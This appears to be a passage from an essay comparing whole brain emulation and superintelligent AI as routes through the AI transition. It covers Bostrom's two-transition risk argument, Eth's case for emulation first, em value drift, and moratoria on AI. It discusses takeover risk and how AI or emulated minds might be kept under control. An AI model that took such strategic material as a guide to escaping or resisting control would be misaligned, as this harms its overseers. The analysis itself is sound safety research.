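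However, openness works against Salamon's plan, because a group that publishes its methods loses much of its lead, and with it the subjective years it hoped to spend on safety.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The amount of hardware an em would need at present supports this. If each em needs 20,000 chips, a thief has to take over a large datacentre unnoticed, but if an em fits on one chip, she can hide copies almost anywhere. Eckersley and Sandberg are less sure of another suggestion, to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them so that more ems exist from the start.

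Early emulation would therefore make a ban easier to enforce, but the ems would get less thinking done per calendar year, because the slow hardware that protects them from theft would also keep them running near human speed.

### Bostrom's second transition

If ems don't hold AI back forever, their world must eventually go through the second transition, to superintelligent AI. Bostrom thinks mature AI would be more powerful than emulation and make it obsolete for almost every purpose. A world that gets emulation first therefore faces two dangerous changes instead of the one it might have faced if AI had come first.

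Write $r_1$ for the chance that the arrival of ems ends in catastrophe, and $r_2$ for the chance that AI does so afterwards. The total risk is

$$R = r_1 + (1 - r_1)\,r_2$$

Suppose that AI built by biological humans would carry a 30 per cent risk and that the arrival of ems would carry a 10 per cent risk. Developing emulation first is then safer only if ems can bring the risk from AI below 22 per cent, or below 12.5 per cent if their own arrival carries a 20 per cent risk. If AI built by humans would carry a risk of only 5 per cent, ems whose arrival carried either of those risks would make things worse however carefully they built AI. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Bostrom finds the emulation route attractive only to someone who is quite pessimistic about how humans would handle AI.

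He does expect the second transition to be less dangerous than a first encounter with AI. Ems would already think fast and be numerous, so AI would have less of an advantage over them and be easier for them to control. He doesn't give this much weight, because the gap could still be wide. It would help more if the ems were also cleverer than most humans, or if the leading group used its head start well. A group that turned its lead into control of the whole world could give its ems as much time as they wanted.

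Bostrom is less sure that the first transition would be safe. People know what human minds can do, but not how those minds would respond to enhancement. An em might inherit human motives, but some humans are selfish and cruel, and even a good person might behave badly when offered the chance to rule the world. He also sees no clear reason why ems would bring slower change than AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to this part of his book, suggests that progress in emulation might even be unusually abrupt.

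He concludes that promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who is very pessimistic about humans controlling AI; is not too worried about brain-like AI, competition between several powers or the second transition; expects emulation and AI to arrive at around the same time by default; and wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late. The third condition now looks doubtful. If AGI comes in the early 2030s, a push for emulation would have to speed up its arrival by well over a decade for it to come first.

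In Bostrom's comparison, ems could lower the total risk even if they made AI arrive sooner, as long as they used their speed and numbers to prepare for it.

### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth accepts that AI would eventually outdo ems and that the second transition would be more dangerous than the first. He would still prefer emulation to come first, because he thinks $r_1$ is small and that ems would reduce $r_2$ considerably.

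On $r_1$, he argues that brains tolerate small errors and that psychologists have experience recognising dangerous people. A bad em would also be unlikely to take over the world immediately, since billions of people already have human-level intelligence and none has managed it. The brain's messy structure would make it hard for an em to improve itself quickly, so humans would have time to intervene.

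As for $r_2$, people could choose especially intelligent and ethical volunteers to upload. Eth expects that more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical. Such ems could also help teach AI human values. Some training methods rely on people judging an AI's behaviour, and ems running at 1,000 times human speed could supply far more judgements in the same time. Eth argues that if a team of such ems couldn't build safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

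Ems might also be more selective about which kind of AI they built. Eth considers brain-like AI the most dangerous kind and admits that working ems might make it easier to build. But he thinks clever ems could avoid it and wait for de novo AI, because their speed would shorten the wait in calendar time. This restraint would affect which kind of AI was built, but might have little effect on when it arrived.

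Eth recognises that the market could undermine this. In Hanson's em economy, employers copy the most profitable workers, who may not be the most ethical. Hanson expects these workers to be patient, law-abiding and careful, which would help, but they would also live in a more competitive world than ours. Companies might decide that safeguards are too expensive.

The market is a serious problem for Eth's argument, which relies on ems being chosen for their ethics and also doing thousands of years of safety work. People could choose ems for their ethics while there were only a few, but those first ems would run at close to human speed. By the time ems were fast and numerous enough to do that much work, employers would probably be choosing most of them.

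### Could anyone trust the ems?

All these plans also require ems to keep the good qualities of the people they came from. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the volunteers would probably be more willing than most people to take risks. And small errors in an em's learning rules could gradually turn a good copy into a different person.

Machine learning could make this problem harder to detect. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an emulation whose makers used trained software in place of brain processes they didn't understand. Such an emulation might act just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else. The essay mainly warns that partial results would speed up AI, but it accepts that a true emulation might be able to end the danger from AI.

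Shulman would deal with changing values by repeatedly restarting ems from a tested file. That could work for inspectors, but it conflicts with Salamon's plan, which needs researchers who develop their ideas over a very long time. Nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane or keep its values for 400 years, let alone 4,000. Researchers could leave notes for fresh copies, but each copy would have to spend part of its working life reading them.

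Ems also may not be more trustworthy than AI. AI developers can test their systems repeatedly, look inside them and retrain them when they misbehave. They could test and inspect an em too, but retraining a copy of a person would be harder to justify and might damage the qualities they wanted to preserve.

### If people had to stop AI first

Because AGI will probably arrive a year or more before the first em, ems may be able to hold AI back only if humans have already stopped it from advancing. If a worldwide moratorium had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each month, it would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting one year and 29 per cent of lasting two. Throughout the moratorium, governments and companies would have to refrain from improving AI even though it would already be cheaper and easier to improve than any em.

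If humans managed that, they would be responsible for the delay up to the first em. Ems could then prolong the delay, for example by serving as inspectors whom every country would admit. They could also end it sooner by working out how to build superintelligence safely and persuading people to go ahead.
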